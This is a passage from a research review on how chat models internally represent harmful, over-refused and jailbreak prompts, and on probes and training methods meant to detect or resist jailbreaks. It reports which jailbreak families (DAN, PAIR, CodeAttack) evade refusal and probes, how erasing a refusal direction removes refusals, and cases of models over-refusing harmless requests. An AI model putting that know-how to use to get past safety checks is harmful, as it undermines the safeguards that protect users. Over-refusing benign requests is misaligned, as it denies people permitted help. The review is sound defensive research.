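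Pan, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding and Mitigating Overrefusal in LLMs*, instead found three separate clusters when they used PCA to plot OR-Bench's hard subset with the harmful and harmless "How to" requests of Zheng and colleagues. The hard-subset prompts were often near the border between the other two clusters. In further plots for Llama-2-7B and Qwen2.5-7B, the full set of 80,000 OR-Bench prompts lay close to the harmless requests, while the hard subset lay closer to the harmful ones.

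| | Zhang and colleagues | Pan and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Models | Llama-3-8B, Mistral-7B, Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-2-7B, Qwen2.5-7B and others |
| Hidden states | Last token, all layers | Last token, final layer |
| Borderline prompts | Over-refused prompts from OR-Bench | OR-Bench's hard subset, and the full set in separate plots |
| Method | Classifier with two possible answers | Two-dimensional PCA plot |
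| Reported result | Overlap with malicious prompts | Separate cluster near the boundary |

Both studies include Qwen2.5-7B and use the last token, so the choice of model or position is unlikely to explain the difference. The method can explain it, because a classifier with only two labels, "benign" and "malicious", cannot identify a third cluster. If borderline prompts formed their own cluster on the malicious side of its boundary, the classifier would produce the result that Zhang and colleagues found. The choice of prompts matters too. Based on Pan and colleagues' plots, a random sample from all 80,000 OR-Bench prompts should have landed mostly on the benign side.

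An invented example shows how a classifier can flag nearly every borderline prompt even when the hidden states distinguish them from harmful ones. Suppose one coordinate measures how alarming the topic is and another measures whether the request is harmful, each with noise of standard deviation 0.5. Everyday prompts have a mean of (−3, −1), harmful prompts (3, 1) and borderline prompts (3, −1). A linear classifier trained on everyday and harmful prompts gives topic three times the weight of harm, because the two classes differ three times as much in topic. The average borderline prompt then lies about five standard deviations on the harmful side of the boundary. A classifier trained on borderline and harmful prompts would use the harm coordinate instead and be right 97.7% of the time.

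Zhang and colleagues' own results hint that over-refused prompts differ from malicious ones in the model's hidden states. When they decoded Llama-3-8B's hidden states into their most likely tokens, layer by layer, benign prompts gave words such as "sure" and "glad", malicious prompts gave "sorry" and "unfortunately", and over-refused prompts gave a mixture of both. If the hidden states of over-refused and malicious prompts had fully coincided, they should have produced the same words.

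The separate cluster in Pan and colleagues' plots is not conclusive either. They judged it by eye, and PCA could have separated the prompts on style alone, since the OR-Bench prompts come from a different source and differ in style from the short "How to" requests.

*Revisiting Over-refusal in Safety-aligned Large Language Models* (2026) reports the direct comparison that both studies lack. It tested a linear probe on the full hidden states of 200 harmful and 200 over-refused prompts. The AUC peaked at 0.858 (95% confidence interval 0.837 to 0.871) in the thirteenth layer, and the separation weakened in deeper layers.

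A classifier with an AUC of 0.858 does much better than chance but would make a poor filter. If the scores of both classes were normally distributed with the same spread, the best threshold would be right about 78% of the time, and a threshold set to flag 1% of the over-refused prompts would catch only about 21% of the harmful ones. This is the best evidence for the overlap view on borderline prompts. The classes differ on average, but many individual prompts can't be told apart, at least with a flat boundary.

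Even this figure could be too optimistic. *Over-Refusal and Representation Subspaces* (2026) reports that similar probes separate wrongly refused prompts from rightly refused ones in early layers, but cautions that this separation may reflect differences in wording, since the two kinds of prompt came from different datasets. The paper also reports that over-refused prompts vary along more dimensions than harmful ones, which makes a single compact borderline region less likely.

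The position of a borderline prompt can still help predict whether a model will refuse it. Pan and colleagues used this idea in RASS, a method that searches for prompts likely to cause over-refusal. In a PCA-reduced space, they measured the direction from harmful prompts to benign prompts that several models refuse. They then took a large pool of candidates, filtered out those that were still toxic, and kept those whose displacement from the harmful prompts best matched that direction. The resulting benchmark, MORBench, has 8,400 prompts in seven languages.

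In English, Llama-2-7B refused 61% of the MORBench prompts, compared with 6% of the original pool. For Llama-2-70B, the figures were 36% and 6%. Refusal rates changed much less in other model families. A 14-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1, for example, refused 9% of the MORBench prompts and 5% of the original pool. Some of the increase for Llama 2 came from the selection method, because the prompts that defined the direction were chosen partly by whether Llama 2 refused them. Llama-2-7B also refused far fewer of the prompts in other languages, from 1% in Italian to 16% in Japanese. The geometry therefore predicted refusals well for one older model family in English, and only weakly elsewhere.

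### Where jailbreaks land

The first measurements of where jailbreaks lie in embedding space date from 2024. They used small samples or models that are now old, such as Vicuna and Llama 2, and are now mainly of historical interest. In one of them, Lin and colleagues found that successful jailbreaks lie closer to the harmless centre than failed ones. Two other studies from that year looked at similarity to a harmfulness direction and at changes from layer to layer.

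Ball, Kreuter and Panickssery (2024), in *Understanding Jailbreak Success*, tested 25 types of jailbreak on 352 harmful prompts in four chat models. To find a harmfulness direction, they had ChatGPT rewrite each harmful prompt as a harmless one, keeping most of the words. They took the mean difference between the hidden states of the harmful and harmless prompts at the end of the instruction. In most of the models, successful jailbreaks were less similar to this direction than the same requests stated plainly. The drop was largest in Vicuna-13B and much smaller in MPT-7B.

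A larger drop in similarity did not make a jailbreak more effective. The poems family lowered the similarity more than almost any other, yet succeeded on only 33% of requests in Vicuna-13B and 30% in Qwen1.5-14B. The evil_confidant family succeeded on 97% in Qwen1.5-14B with a smaller drop. Ball and colleagues infer that reducing the harm signal may not be the only way jailbreaks work. Other researchers have since proposed that some jailbreaks suppress refusal and leave the harm signal in place.

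Cosine similarity can also fall even when the harm signal has not changed, because the measure divides by the length of the whole vector. Suppose a hidden state has a component of 3 along the harmfulness direction and 4 perpendicular to it, which gives a cosine similarity of 0.6. If a jailbreak's added text raises the perpendicular component to 9 and leaves the other at 3, the similarity falls to 0.32. A probe that uses only the component along the harmfulness direction would give both prompts the same score.

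In *EEG-Defender*, Zhao, Dou and Huang (2024) used PCA plots to compare 60 benign prompts, 60 harmful prompts and 60 successful jailbreaks from four families across the layers of three chat models, Llama 2, Vicuna and Guanaco. Around layer 6, the jailbreaks lay near the harmful prompts. They moved slightly towards the benign ones by layer 12 and further by layers 28 and 32. In the final layer, jailbreaks were spread throughout the space in Llama 2 and lay around the boundary between benign and harmful prompts in Vicuna and Guanaco. Zhao and colleagues concluded that the early layers still represent a jailbreak much like a harmful request.

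Gao, Geng and colleagues (2025), in *Shaping the Safety Boundaries*, argue that small samples had led earlier studies to contradictory findings. They collected 32,507 prompts for Vicuna-7B: 20,000 benign, 8,556 harmful and 3,951 jailbreaks from seven families. When they repeated Zhao and colleagues' analysis with the original 60 prompts of each type, jailbreaks at layer 27 lay close to benign prompts. With 500 of each type, jailbreaks lay apart from both benign and harmful prompts. When they similarly reran another study's t-SNE plot at layer 14 with more prompts, the jailbreaks went from lying between the two classes to clustering on the harmful side. Sample size may not fully explain these changes, because PCA and t-SNE compute a new layout for every sample.

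Gao and colleagues mapped the full dataset using multidimensional scaling, which places points on a plane while preserving the distances between them as closely as possible. Harmful prompts clustered together, and jailbreaks moved out of that cluster. To measure the shift, the researchers drew a ball around the centre of the harmful prompts, large enough to contain 80% of them. Fewer than 40% of the jailbreaks fell inside it.

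The caption of the paper's main figure describes jailbreaks as moving into the benign space, but the text describes them as forming distinct regions with minimal overlap. The text places them closer to benign prompts in the middle layers and partly back inside the harmful region in the deep layers. This contradicts Zhao and colleagues, who found jailbreaks near harmful prompts in the early layers and near benign prompts in the late ones.

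Another experiment by Gao and colleagues suggests that refusal can fail even when a hidden state does not resemble a benign one. They moved the hidden states of harmful prompts by a fixed distance in random directions. The refusal rate started above 99% and fell as they increased the distance, with a sharp drop over a narrow range. These states have 4,096 coordinates, so a random direction is very unlikely to lead to the benign cluster. The experiment probably overstates how often the model complied, because Gao and colleagues counted any reply without a stock refusal phrase as a failure to refuse.

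The ball is a crude measure because it gives every direction equal weight. In the earlier invented example, two coordinates encode topic and only one separates the classes. A ball that contains 80% of the harmful prompts also contains about 75% of the benign ones, yet a flat boundary separates the two classes with few errors. Whether a prompt lies inside such a ball is therefore little guide to whether a classifier could recognise it. Gao and colleagues' statement that harmful and benign prompts are not linearly separable in most layers calls for the same caution, because they base it on two-dimensional plots.

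More recent t-SNE plots in *TERM* (2026), a study of jailbreak defences, also show jailbreaks spread across several regions. The plots compare jailbreak families with four sets of benign prompts, including mathematics problems and general instructions. Each point represents the change that the twelfth layer of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct makes to its input. Some families formed fairly distinct clusters, while others overlapped each other or lay close to benign prompts, and the layout changed with the benign set. The claim that jailbreaks look benign is therefore too general, even for one layer of one model.

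### Why a shift does not prove inseparability

Jailbreaks can move most of the way to the benign cluster and still be recognisable, as long as some direction in the embedding space separates them from benign prompts.

Trained classifiers often still find a difference between harmful and benign prompts. In a second experiment, Zhao and colleagues used 5,082 real user prompts, of which 384 were harmful. At each layer, they trained classifiers on the benign prompts and on the harmful ones that the model refused, then tested them on harmful prompts that it had failed to refuse. Accuracy exceeded 80% in layers up to the twelfth in both Llama 2 and Vicuna, but this figure does not show how many benign prompts the classifiers would flag. *Jailbreaking Leaves a Trace* (2026) reports that a small classifier reliably separated jailbreaks from benign prompts from early layers onwards. *The Geometry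 of Harmfulness in Multi-Turn Attacks* (2026) reports that harmfulness also remained more separable than refusal in attacks spread over several turns of conversation.

These results count against complete overlap between jailbreaks and ordinary benign prompts. But these classifiers, like those of Zhou and colleagues, may have detected the wrapping rather than the harm. The overlap view depends more on whether hidden states still distinguish harmful from harmless content when both have the same wrapping, which is a harder question.

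Inseparability has a precise definition. Let p₁(x) and p₀(x) be the probability densities of hidden states for harmful and benign prompts, with equal numbers of each. The lowest error rate that any classifier could achieve is

ε = ½ ∫ min[p₁(x), p₀(x)] dx

ε is 0 if the classes do not overlap and 0.5 if their distributions are identical. Nobody can compute this integral directly in thousands of dimensions, but any classifier's error rate on new prompts gives an approximate upper bound. If a classifier has a 5% error rate, ε is at most about 5%. A 40% error rate leaves open the possibility that ε is much lower, because a better classifier may exist. One good classifier is therefore enough to show that the classes are separable, but it takes repeated failures of good attempts to infer that they are not.

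A convincing test for jailbreaks would put harmful and benign requests on the same topics into the same wrappings. Researchers would train classifiers directly on those prompts and test them on wrappings and topics left out of training. They would try flat and curved boundaries at every layer, both at the end of the request and at the end of the markers that follow it, and add training examples until the error stopped falling. If the error was still well above zero, the hidden states would probably lack a usable distinction.

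The test by Mishra and colleagues comes closest to testing this view, since it included benign prompts in jailbreak wrapping and tried both flat and curved boundaries. But their classifiers were trained on ordinary prompts, so the errors show that the learned boundary did not work well on reworded ones. Training on reworded prompts might produce a better boundary.

The probe with an AUC of 0.858 is closer to the right test for borderline prompts, but it would be more informative with curved boundaries, larger samples and prompts matched by topic. Researchers would also need to compare the remaining error with how often people disagree about the labels. If reviewers disagree about whether a model should answer in a tenth of the cases, an error of a few per cent could reflect that disagreement rather than a failure of the model to represent the difference.

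## The view that harmfulness and refusal are two separate signals

A third view is that a chat model's hidden states carry one signal for whether a request is harmful and another for whether the model is about to refuse it. A jailbreak that the model answers could then resemble harmful prompts on the first signal and benign prompts on the second. A harmless question that the model wrongly refuses could show the opposite pattern. If this view is right, whether harmful and benign prompts overlap depends on the token and layer at which researchers read the hidden state.

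### The refusal direction

This view grew out of earlier work on refusal alone. Arditi, Obeso and colleagues studied 13 chat models with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024). At each layer and each template marker after the user's request, they subtracted the mean hidden state of 128 harmless instructions from that of 128 harmful ones. They kept the difference that best controlled refusal on a second set of prompts. Erasing this refusal direction from the hidden states sharply reduced refusals of harmful requests, and adding it made the models refuse harmless ones. For example, Gemma 7B declined to list the health benefits of yoga on the grounds that yoga could be dangerous.

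In the yoga example, adding the direction may have made the model treat yoga as harmful, or it may have triggered a refusal that the model then generated a justification for. The method doesn't distinguish between these explanations, because the harmful instructions were also the ones that the models refused. There may also be more than one such direction. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) reports distinct directions for 11 kinds of refusal, although adding any of them produced about the same trade-off between refusal and over-refusal.

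### Four groups of prompts, read at two tokens

To separate harmfulness from refusal, researchers need harmful prompts that the model accepts or harmless prompts that it refuses. In *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025; not the *EEG-Defender* team) sorted plainly worded requests into four groups by harmfulness and by the model's response. They located the clusters for the two groups on which the model behaved as intended, refused harmful requests and accepted harmless ones, and then checked which cluster each of the other two groups was closer to.

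| Group | Closer to, at the last token of the request | Closer to, at the last template marker |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful but accepted | Refused harmful requests | Accepted harmless requests |
| Harmless but refused | Accepted harmless requests | Refused harmful requests |

At the end of the request, the model's hidden states grouped by whether the request was harmful, but a few tokens later, just before the reply, they grouped by whether the model refused.

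The two-signal view could explain some of the evidence for overlap. Zhang and colleagues' classifiers grouped over-refused prompts with malicious ones, and Lin and colleagues found that successful jailbreaks were closer to the centre of the harmless prompts than failed ones were. Both studies used the hidden state at the last token. If that token was the last template marker, the two-signal view predicts both results, because the hidden state there would reflect the model's response.

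However, the "harmful but accepted" group may include many prompts that the model would normally refuse, which would help explain why they lie close to refused ones. For the reading at the end of the request, Zhao and colleagues ran each model without the closing template markers to determine which prompts it accepted. Mishra and colleagues repeated this on 18 models and found that refusals dropped mostly because the replies became incoherent. In Llama-3-8B, the group grew from 39 to 226 prompts, but the share with real compliance fell from 88% to 10%.

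Mishra and colleagues tested the same claim in another way, with the full template in place. They compared pairs of models on prompts that one model refused and the other answered. For models A and B, let π(A,B) be the AUC with which A's internal score ranks the prompts A refused above those it answered. Their disagreement statistic is

Π = π(A,B) + π(B,A) − 1

If the two models gave identical scores to each prompt, those scores could match A's refusals only as far as they failed to match B's, so the two AUCs would add up to 1 and Π would be 0. A positive Π means the scores follow each model's own decisions. For comparison, using each model's probability of opening with a refusal word as the score gave a Π of 0.45.

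Across 1,048 prompts, the median Π was 0.04 at the end of the request and 0.23 at the last marker. On the reworded prompts described earlier, the values were 0.05 and 0.42. In roughly the first 40% of the layers, the signal at the last marker was as independent of the model's decision as the signal at the end of the request. It became tied to the decision only in later layers.

This is better evidence for two signals than the clustering, because it doesn't depend on the doubtful group. But the separation isn't perfect. In 6 of the 15 models, the score at the end of the request distinguished harmless prompts that the model refused from those it answered, even among prompts that other models refused equally often. The test also shows only that the earlier signal is largely shared between models, so the signal could be harmfulness or some other property of the text that different models represent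 similarly.

### The reply inversion test

Zhao and colleagues define the harmfulness direction as the difference between the mean hidden states of harmful and harmless requests at the last token of the request. In Llama 2, its cosine similarity to the refusal direction is only about 0.1. Adding either direction to the hidden states of a harmless request (steering) can make the model refuse, so refusals alone can't show whether the two directions do different things.

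In the reply inversion test, the harmfulness and refusal signals have opposite effects on the model's reply. The prompt describes what a user wants and asks whether it could cause harm. The model must answer "Certainly" if it could and "No" otherwise, so an affirmative word indicates harm. The table shows the typical results.

| Request | No steering | Harmfulness direction | Refusal direction added |
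|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless, such as making a cake | No | Certainly (direction added) | No |
| Harmful | Certainly | No (direction subtracted) | No |

The strongest evidence is that steering along the harmfulness direction changes the model's answer from "No" to "Certainly" for harmless requests. The same direction makes the model refuse in ordinary use, so it can't work simply by promoting negative words. When the model is steered along the refusal direction, its "No" for harmless requests is weak evidence, because it gave that answer without steering. Its change from "Certainly" to "No" for harmful requests is more informative, because the answer should have stayed "Certainly" if steering had made the requests seem more harmful.

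A reader of an online summary of the study objected that "No" answers the question, whereas a real refusal would decline to answer it. If so, the refusal direction failed to cause a refusal in this test. The researchers replied that the name "refusal direction" mainly describes what the direction does. They said that adding it makes a model produce refusal-like words, which vary with the context. They left open whether models represent the idea of declining at all. They expected that without the instruction to choose between "Certainly" and "No", the model would produce a mixture of refusals and answers resembling "No".

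The objection weakens the claim about what the refusal direction represents more than the claim that the two directions differ. A larger concern is that Reblitz-Richardson (2026), in *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows*, reproduced the reply inversion result in a Qwen model but not in a Llama model.

### Latent Guard

If a model registers a jailbreak as harmful while failing to refuse it, a filter could read the harmfulness signal directly. Zhao and colleagues built one called Latent Guard. For a prompt x, it compares the hidden state h at the end of the request with the mean states m₁ and m₀ of 100 harmful and 100 harmless training prompts, and averages over the layers:

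s(x) = average over layers of [cos(h, m₁) − cos(h, m₀)]

Latent Guard flags a prompt when s(x) is zero or more. It correctly classified 75% of the persuasion jailbreaks that had succeeded against Qwen2, compared with 17.8% for Llama Guard 3. Fine-tuning models to accept harmful requests changed their internal signal of harmfulness very little, which suggests that the signal is durable.

The comparison on persuasion prompts used only harmful prompts, so a filter that flagged everything would have scored 100%. Mishra and colleagues tested Latent Guard on their reworded prompts, which include benign ones. Its median AUC was 0.62, and increasing its training set to 2,000 prompts per class raised this only to 0.65. Both figures are below the word-count classifier's 0.75.

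They also compared harmful and benign requests wrapped in the same kind of jailbreak. For each model, they added the share of harmful prompts that Latent Guard missed to the share of benign prompts it flagged. Flagging at random gives a total of 1. Latent Guard's totals ranged from 0.78 to 0.96, while Llama Guard 3's total was 0.50.

Llama Guard 3's poor result on persuasion prompts seems to come from its threshold. Of the plainly worded requests it flagged in Mishra and colleagues' data, it flagged the persuasive versions of only 11%. But it ranked persuasive versions above benign prompts almost as well as it ranked plain versions above them. When the false-positive rate was matched to that of each model's own refusals, Llama Guard 3 caught 40% of the harmful reworded prompts and Latent Guard caught 23%.

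Moving Latent Guard to the last template marker raised its detection rate to 44%, compared with 32% for the models' refusals. But the signal there follows the refusal decision, so the filter no longer checks the model independently. Part of the gain also came from the way the researchers counted refusals, which was to search replies for stock phrases. This missed refusals worded differently. When another model reviewed 135 replies to harmful prompts that this method had counted as answers, it found that only 13 gave harmful help.

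Both versions wrongly flagged a harmless prompt that asked for synonyms of "happy" that the user could "murder" in an essay. Llama-3-8B answered the prompt, but the version reading the end of the request flagged it. Gemma-3-12B wrongly refused it, and only the version reading the last marker also flagged it.

### Where three jailbreak families land

In *HARC*, published in July 2026, Chua, Wu and colleagues measured both signals for successful jailbreaks. At each layer and token position, they took the difference between the mean activations for 300 harmful AdvBench prompts and 300 harmless UltraChat prompts, and scaled it to length 1. The result at the last token of the request is the harmfulness direction, and the result at a template marker after the request is the refusal direction.

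In the 32-layer Llama-3.1-8B, the two directions are most alike around layer 12 and diverge in layers 20 to 28. Qwen2.5-7B has no such middle-layer peak. The cosine similarity between its two directions stays between 0.05 and 0.17 in most layers and rises at the end. The table shows where successful jailbreaks from three families fall on both signals in the late layers. For comparison, openly harmful prompts are high on both signals and benign prompts are low on both.

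| Family | Llama-3.1-8B: harmfulness | Llama-3.1-8B: refusal | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| DAN | High | Low | Moderate to high on both, nearer to harmful prompts |
| PAIR | Negative | Raised | Moderate to high on both |
| CodeAttack | Low | Low | Overlaps benign prompts |

The Llama results help explain why earlier studies disagreed. DAN prompts look harmful on one signal and benign on the other, while CodeAttack prompts look benign on both. PAIR prompts have a weaker harmfulness signal than ordinary benign prompts. Chua and colleagues suggest this is because PAIR prompts resemble educational or safety-related questions.

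The two-signal view does not easily explain the PAIR result, in which prompts had a raised refusal signal just before the reply, yet the model answered them. The signal may have been too weak to cause a refusal, refusal may also depend on the harmfulness signal, or the measured direction may partly track something other than refusal. The three-way pattern is also less general than the paper's summary implies, since in Qwen neither DAN nor PAIR clearly loses one signal while keeping the other.

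### Signals during the reply

A model keeps computing hidden states as it writes its reply, so harm not detected in the prompt may show up in later states. Chua and colleagues averaged the hidden states over the first 32 tokens of harmful, benign and refusing replies, and used these averages to define two further directions. The harmfulness direction runs from the mean of the benign replies to the mean of the harmful replies, and the refusal direction runs from the mean of the harmful replies to the mean of the refusals.

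Replies to DAN and PAIR prompts resembled other harmful replies on both signals. Replies to CodeAttack prompts were distinguishable from benign replies, but their signals were weaker than those of other harmful replies. Chua and colleagues conclude that the models detect harmful content while producing it, but too late to stop.

The plot for each family shows the token at which the signal peaked, which makes the separation look larger than it would at a fixed position. The refusal signal in the reply was high even while the model was complying, so it can't be enough to cause a refusal. The harmfulness signal may still be useful to a monitor, but it appears only after the model has written part of the harmful text.

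Zero isn't the natural baseline for the cosine similarity between the two reply directions. Both definitions use the mean of the harmful replies, with opposite signs, so the similarity would be −0.5 if the three means were equally far apart. At layer 27, it was 0.27 in Llama and 0.69 in Qwen, so the two reply directions point in much the same direction in Qwen.

The harmfulness signal can also build up over a conversation. *The Geometry of Harmfulness in Multi-Turn Attacks* tested three chat models on three families of attacks. The models' hidden states separated harmful conversations from benign ones better in later turns, and best once the model had processed the whole conversation. This may be only because later messages state the harmful aim more openly. The study also found only a weak similarity between the harmfulness and refusal directions, but it measured refusal indirectly, as the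 difference between successful and failed attacks.

In models that write out their reasoning before replying, some of the refusal signal is in that written reasoning. *Beyond a Single Direction* (2026) found that steering the hidden states had less effect when the reasoning text stayed fixed. Reasoning taken from a run in which the model was steered and complied also influenced the model after the steering stopped. Reading a single token before the reply could therefore miss part of the decision in these models.

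### Training the two signals to rise together

HARC is also the name of a training method, short for Harmfulness-And-Refusal Coupling. It aims to make both signals rise on harmful prompts, so that a jailbreak would have to suppress both. Let p(harm) be the cosine similarity between the hidden state at the end of the request and the harmfulness direction, and let p(ref) be the corresponding value for refusal at the template marker. The losses for harmful and harmless prompts are

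L(harmful) = max(0, 0.5 − p(harm)) + max(0, 0.5 − p(ref))

L(harmless) = max(0, p(harm)) + max(0, p(ref))

Suppose a harmful prompt has p(harm) = 0.6 and p(ref) = 0.1. The first term is 0 and the second is 0.4, so training raises only the refusal signal. The two signals become coupled because training repeatedly raises both on harmful prompts and lowers both on harmless ones, although no term links them directly.

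The method applies the same losses to the reply signals. It also trains the model to write refusals to harmful prompts and penalises changes to its predictions on harmless ones. Chua and colleagues applied the coupling at up to four layers. They chose layers where harmfulness and refusal pointed in different directions and each direction stayed similar from prompt to reply. They recomputed the directions every 200 steps because training changes them.

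They tested the method on jailbreaks from the PAIR, PAP, DeepInception and CodeAttack families. XSTest and CoCoNot measure refusals of benign prompts. Each cell gives the values before and after training.

| Model | Average attack score | CodeAttack score | XSTest refusals | CoCoNot refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.430 → 0.092 | 0.350 → 0.290 | 10.9% → 3.5% | 7.4% → 8.1% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.632 → 0.133 | 0.417 → 0.340 | 9.1% → 2.6% | 9.4% → 4.2% |
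| Llama-3.1-70B | 0.618 → 0.064 | 0.688 → 0.242 | 4.8% → 6.5% | 2.0% → 7.4% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 0.523 → 0.148 | 0.632 → 0.438 | 0.4% → 3.5% | 2.7% → 14.8% |

In the two smaller models, the average attack score fell by factors of 4.67 and 4.75, with little change in general ability. For this score, a judge model rated each reply from 1 to 5, and the researchers rescaled the average to run from 0 to 1. The paper calls the result an attack success rate, but it isn't the share of attacks that succeeded. A score of 0.09 could mean that the model fully complied with 9 prompts in 100, or that it gave only a warning or general information in 36 replies in 100.

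The over-refusal results are good for the smaller models but worse for the larger ones. Both large models refused more benign prompts than before on both test sets, and Qwen2.5-72B's rate on CoCoNot rose more than fivefold. The paper nevertheless describes over-refusal in these models as close to the original level.

Some of the improvement in safety came from ordinary refusal training. On the three families used to compare versions of the method, the original Llama-3.1-8B scored 0.492. Refusal training with the penalty on changed predictions, but without coupling, lowered this to 0.233, and the full method lowered it to 0.120. For Qwen2.5-7B, the scores were 0.631, 0.400 and 0.173. Coupling accounted for about 30% of the total reduction in Llama and half of it in Qwen. Coupling also lowered refusals on XSTest, from 6.5% to 3.5% in Llama and from 9.6% to 2.6% in Qwen.

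After training, DAN and PAIR prompts moved into the region of openly harmful prompts, but CodeAttack prompts stayed with the benign ones. Chua and colleagues explain that the loss amplifies signals already present, and CodeAttack prompts had almost none. They did not test attacks designed to defeat the method.

### How separate are the signals?

A low cosine similarity between two directions is weak evidence that they represent different things. HARC reads its two directions at different tokens, and changing only the reading method can rotate a direction substantially. For example, Llorente-Saguer's two harmfulness directions are 73 degrees apart, a cosine similarity of only 0.29.

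AdvBench and UltraChat prompts differ in wording as well as harm, and chat models usually refuse AdvBench prompts and answer UltraChat ones. The difference between their mean activations at either token could therefore reflect harm, refusal or style. The evidence for labelling one direction "harmfulness" and the other "refusal" comes mainly from the steering tests and Mishra and colleagues' comparison of models.

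*Breaking Refusal in the First Half* (2026) shows that a low cosine similarity between a harm direction and a refusal direction can be misleading evidence that the two are separate features. An earlier version of the analysis found a similarity of about 0.1 using XSTest and concluded that they were separate. The paper withdrew that claim after a test that varied harm and alarming wording independently. Refusal depended mainly on whether a prompt was harmful, and over-refusals of alarming but benign prompts had caused much of the apparent separation.

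Refusal can also depend on the harmfulness signal even if the two are separate. Reblitz-Richardson took 42 matched pairs of requests and swapped, within each pair, the components of OLMo-3's hidden states along a set of directions that represent moral content. Swapping a single harm direction affected refusal about as much as swapping the whole set, whereas moral judgements changed more with each increase in the number of directions swapped. This suggests that refusal in OLMo-3 depends on a narrow harm signal and uses little of the model's other moral information. In Llama, refusal drew on broader moral content.

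Reblitz-Richardson also compared OLMo-3 before and after it was trained as an assistant. The refusal directions in the two versions had a cosine similarity of only 0.155, compared with 0.757 for the moral directions. Safety training seems to create most of the refusal signal, while the moral content it can draw on is largely already present.

The two-signal view therefore explains some of the apparent overlap, especially for prompts that a model refuses or answers wrongly. It doesn't explain the overlap for CodeAttack prompts, which group with benign prompts on both signals. Another direction might still separate them, and Chua and colleagues suggest including such jailbreaks when computing the directions. Doing so would also require benign requests in the same format as a control.

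## Does the measured separation reflect harm or wording?

A probe can separate two sets of prompts by any feature on which they differ. Researchers usually take harmful and benign prompts from different datasets, and those datasets differ in topic, sentence form and style as well as in harm. A probe that tracks style can score almost perfectly on such data, but it will miss harmful requests written in an unfamiliar style and flag harmless ones that resemble the harmful training prompts in style.

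A tiny difference in form can separate a harmful dataset from a benign one. Llorente-Saguer found that a rule based only on a prompt's final punctuation separated AdvBench from Alpaca with an AUC above 0.99. Nobody can list every such difference in advance, so researchers have tested probes on new datasets, edited prompts and matched pairs.

### Probes on unfamiliar datasets

Wang, Wei and colleagues argue in *False Sense of Security* (2025) that probes learn superficial patterns instead of harm. They trained probes on the final layer's hidden state at the last token in seven chat models with 4 to 72 billion parameters. The probes were more than 98% accurate when the training and test prompts came from the same two datasets, one harmful and one benign.

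Wang and colleagues then tested probes under distribution shift, where the test data differs from the training data. They trained new probes on Alpaca and one of two harmful sets, BeaverTailsEval or ForbiddenQuestions, and tested them on HarmBench, AdvBench and Dolly, a set of harmless instructions. The table gives the share of each test set that the probes flagged. A good probe would flag few prompts from Dolly and most from the other two.

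| Model | Harmful training set | Dolly (harmless) | HarmBench | AdvBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | BeaverTailsEval | 14.0% | 29.0% | 41.7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | ForbiddenQuestions | 5.8% | 7.5% | 15.2% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | BeaverTailsEval | 14.4% | 13.0% | 16.7% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | ForbiddenQuestions | 5.4% | 0.5% | 0.4% |
| Gemma-3-27B | BeaverTailsEval | 20.8% | 16.5% | 21.7% |
| Gemma-3-27B | ForbiddenQuestions | 10.2% | 0.0% | 1.2% |

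After training on ForbiddenQuestions, the Llama-3.1-8B probe flagged 7.5% of HarmBench's harmful requests and 5.8% of Dolly's harmless prompts. Across all seven models and both training sets, 9 of the 14 probes flagged a larger share of Dolly than of HarmBench. A badly placed threshold can't explain this result on its own, because if harmful prompts generally scored higher than harmless ones, even a threshold that was far too high would flag a larger share of HarmBench.

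The choice of training sets may explain part of the failure. ForbiddenQuestions consists of questions, whereas AdvBench consists of direct instructions, so a probe that had partly learned to flag questions would miss harmful instructions. This is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because Dolly also contains questions and the probes flagged few of its prompts.

Llorente-Saguer's direction, fitted to AdvBench and Alpaca, did much better on HarmBench, with an average AUC of 0.96. HarmBench's standard requests are partly modelled on AdvBench's, so the shift from the training data was smaller. The two studies also used different hidden states and fitted their probes differently. Together, the results suggest that a probe's success on new data depends heavily on how closely those data resemble its training data.

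Wang and colleagues also trained naive Bayes classifiers, which only count single words and short word sequences. On familiar data these were 84% to 100% accurate, and most exceeded 95%. Even probes on the models' first layer, where a model has barely begun to combine the words of a prompt, were 94% to 98% accurate. The familiar-data test is evidently too easy to show what a probe uses. The later-layer probes may still rely on something other than word counts, because two classifiers can pass an easy test in different ways.

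### Harmless content in the same sentence

In a more direct test, Wang and colleagues had GPT-4o replace the harmful words in each harmful prompt with harmless ones while keeping the grammar and length, so "How to make a bomb" became "How to make a bread". They then had GPT-4o paraphrase the harmless versions to change their sentence structure. They had trained the probes only on benign prompts and the original harmful ones.

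For Llama-3.1-8B with AdvBench and Alpaca, the probe's accuracy was 99.5% on the original data, 96.0% on the paraphrases and 20.6% on the harmless versions, which means it flagged 79.4% of them as harmful. (The paper's caption says that accuracy on the harmless versions stayed high, but its numbers contradict this.) Across three models, four harmful datasets and two benign ones, the probes flagged between 63% and 92% of the harmless versions.

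The experiment varies harm and phrasing, so its results fit in a four-cell table. The figures are for Llama-3.1-8B and AdvBench.

| | Original phrasing | New phrasing |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful content | Nearly all flagged | No result |
| Harmless content | 79.4% flagged | 4.0% flagged |

The bottom row is good evidence that the sentence frame alone can trigger these probes. The empty cell prevents a stronger conclusion because paraphrased harmful requests were not tested, and without them a probe that called every paraphrase harmless would also have scored well. If the probe had passed these requests as harmless too, its output would have depended almost entirely on phrasing, whereas if it had flagged them, it would have been using harm as well as phrasing.

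GPT-4o's writing may have affected the results. An earlier OpenAI model wrote Alpaca, so the paraphrases may have looked harmless partly because their style resembled Alpaca's. The harmless versions may have looked harmful partly because of their wording. Wang and colleagues' instructions asked for replacements that look or sound like the original words, such as "lauder clothes" for "launder money". "Lauder clothes" is not natural English, and a model might represent it as a misspelling of the harmful phrase.

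Wang and colleagues also report that their probes flagged 40% to 80% of XSTest's safe prompts, which they attribute to alarming words. But not all probes tend to flag such words. *The Entanglement Wall* reports on five models whose probes, trained on AdvBench and Alpaca, flagged at most 1.2% of the same safe prompts at thresholds that caught at least 94% of new AdvBench requests.

The low false-positive rate is still weak evidence that those probes detect harm. A word-based classifier with the same training separated AdvBench from XSTest's safe prompts with an AUC of 0.976, so a classifier can tell the two sets apart by wording alone.

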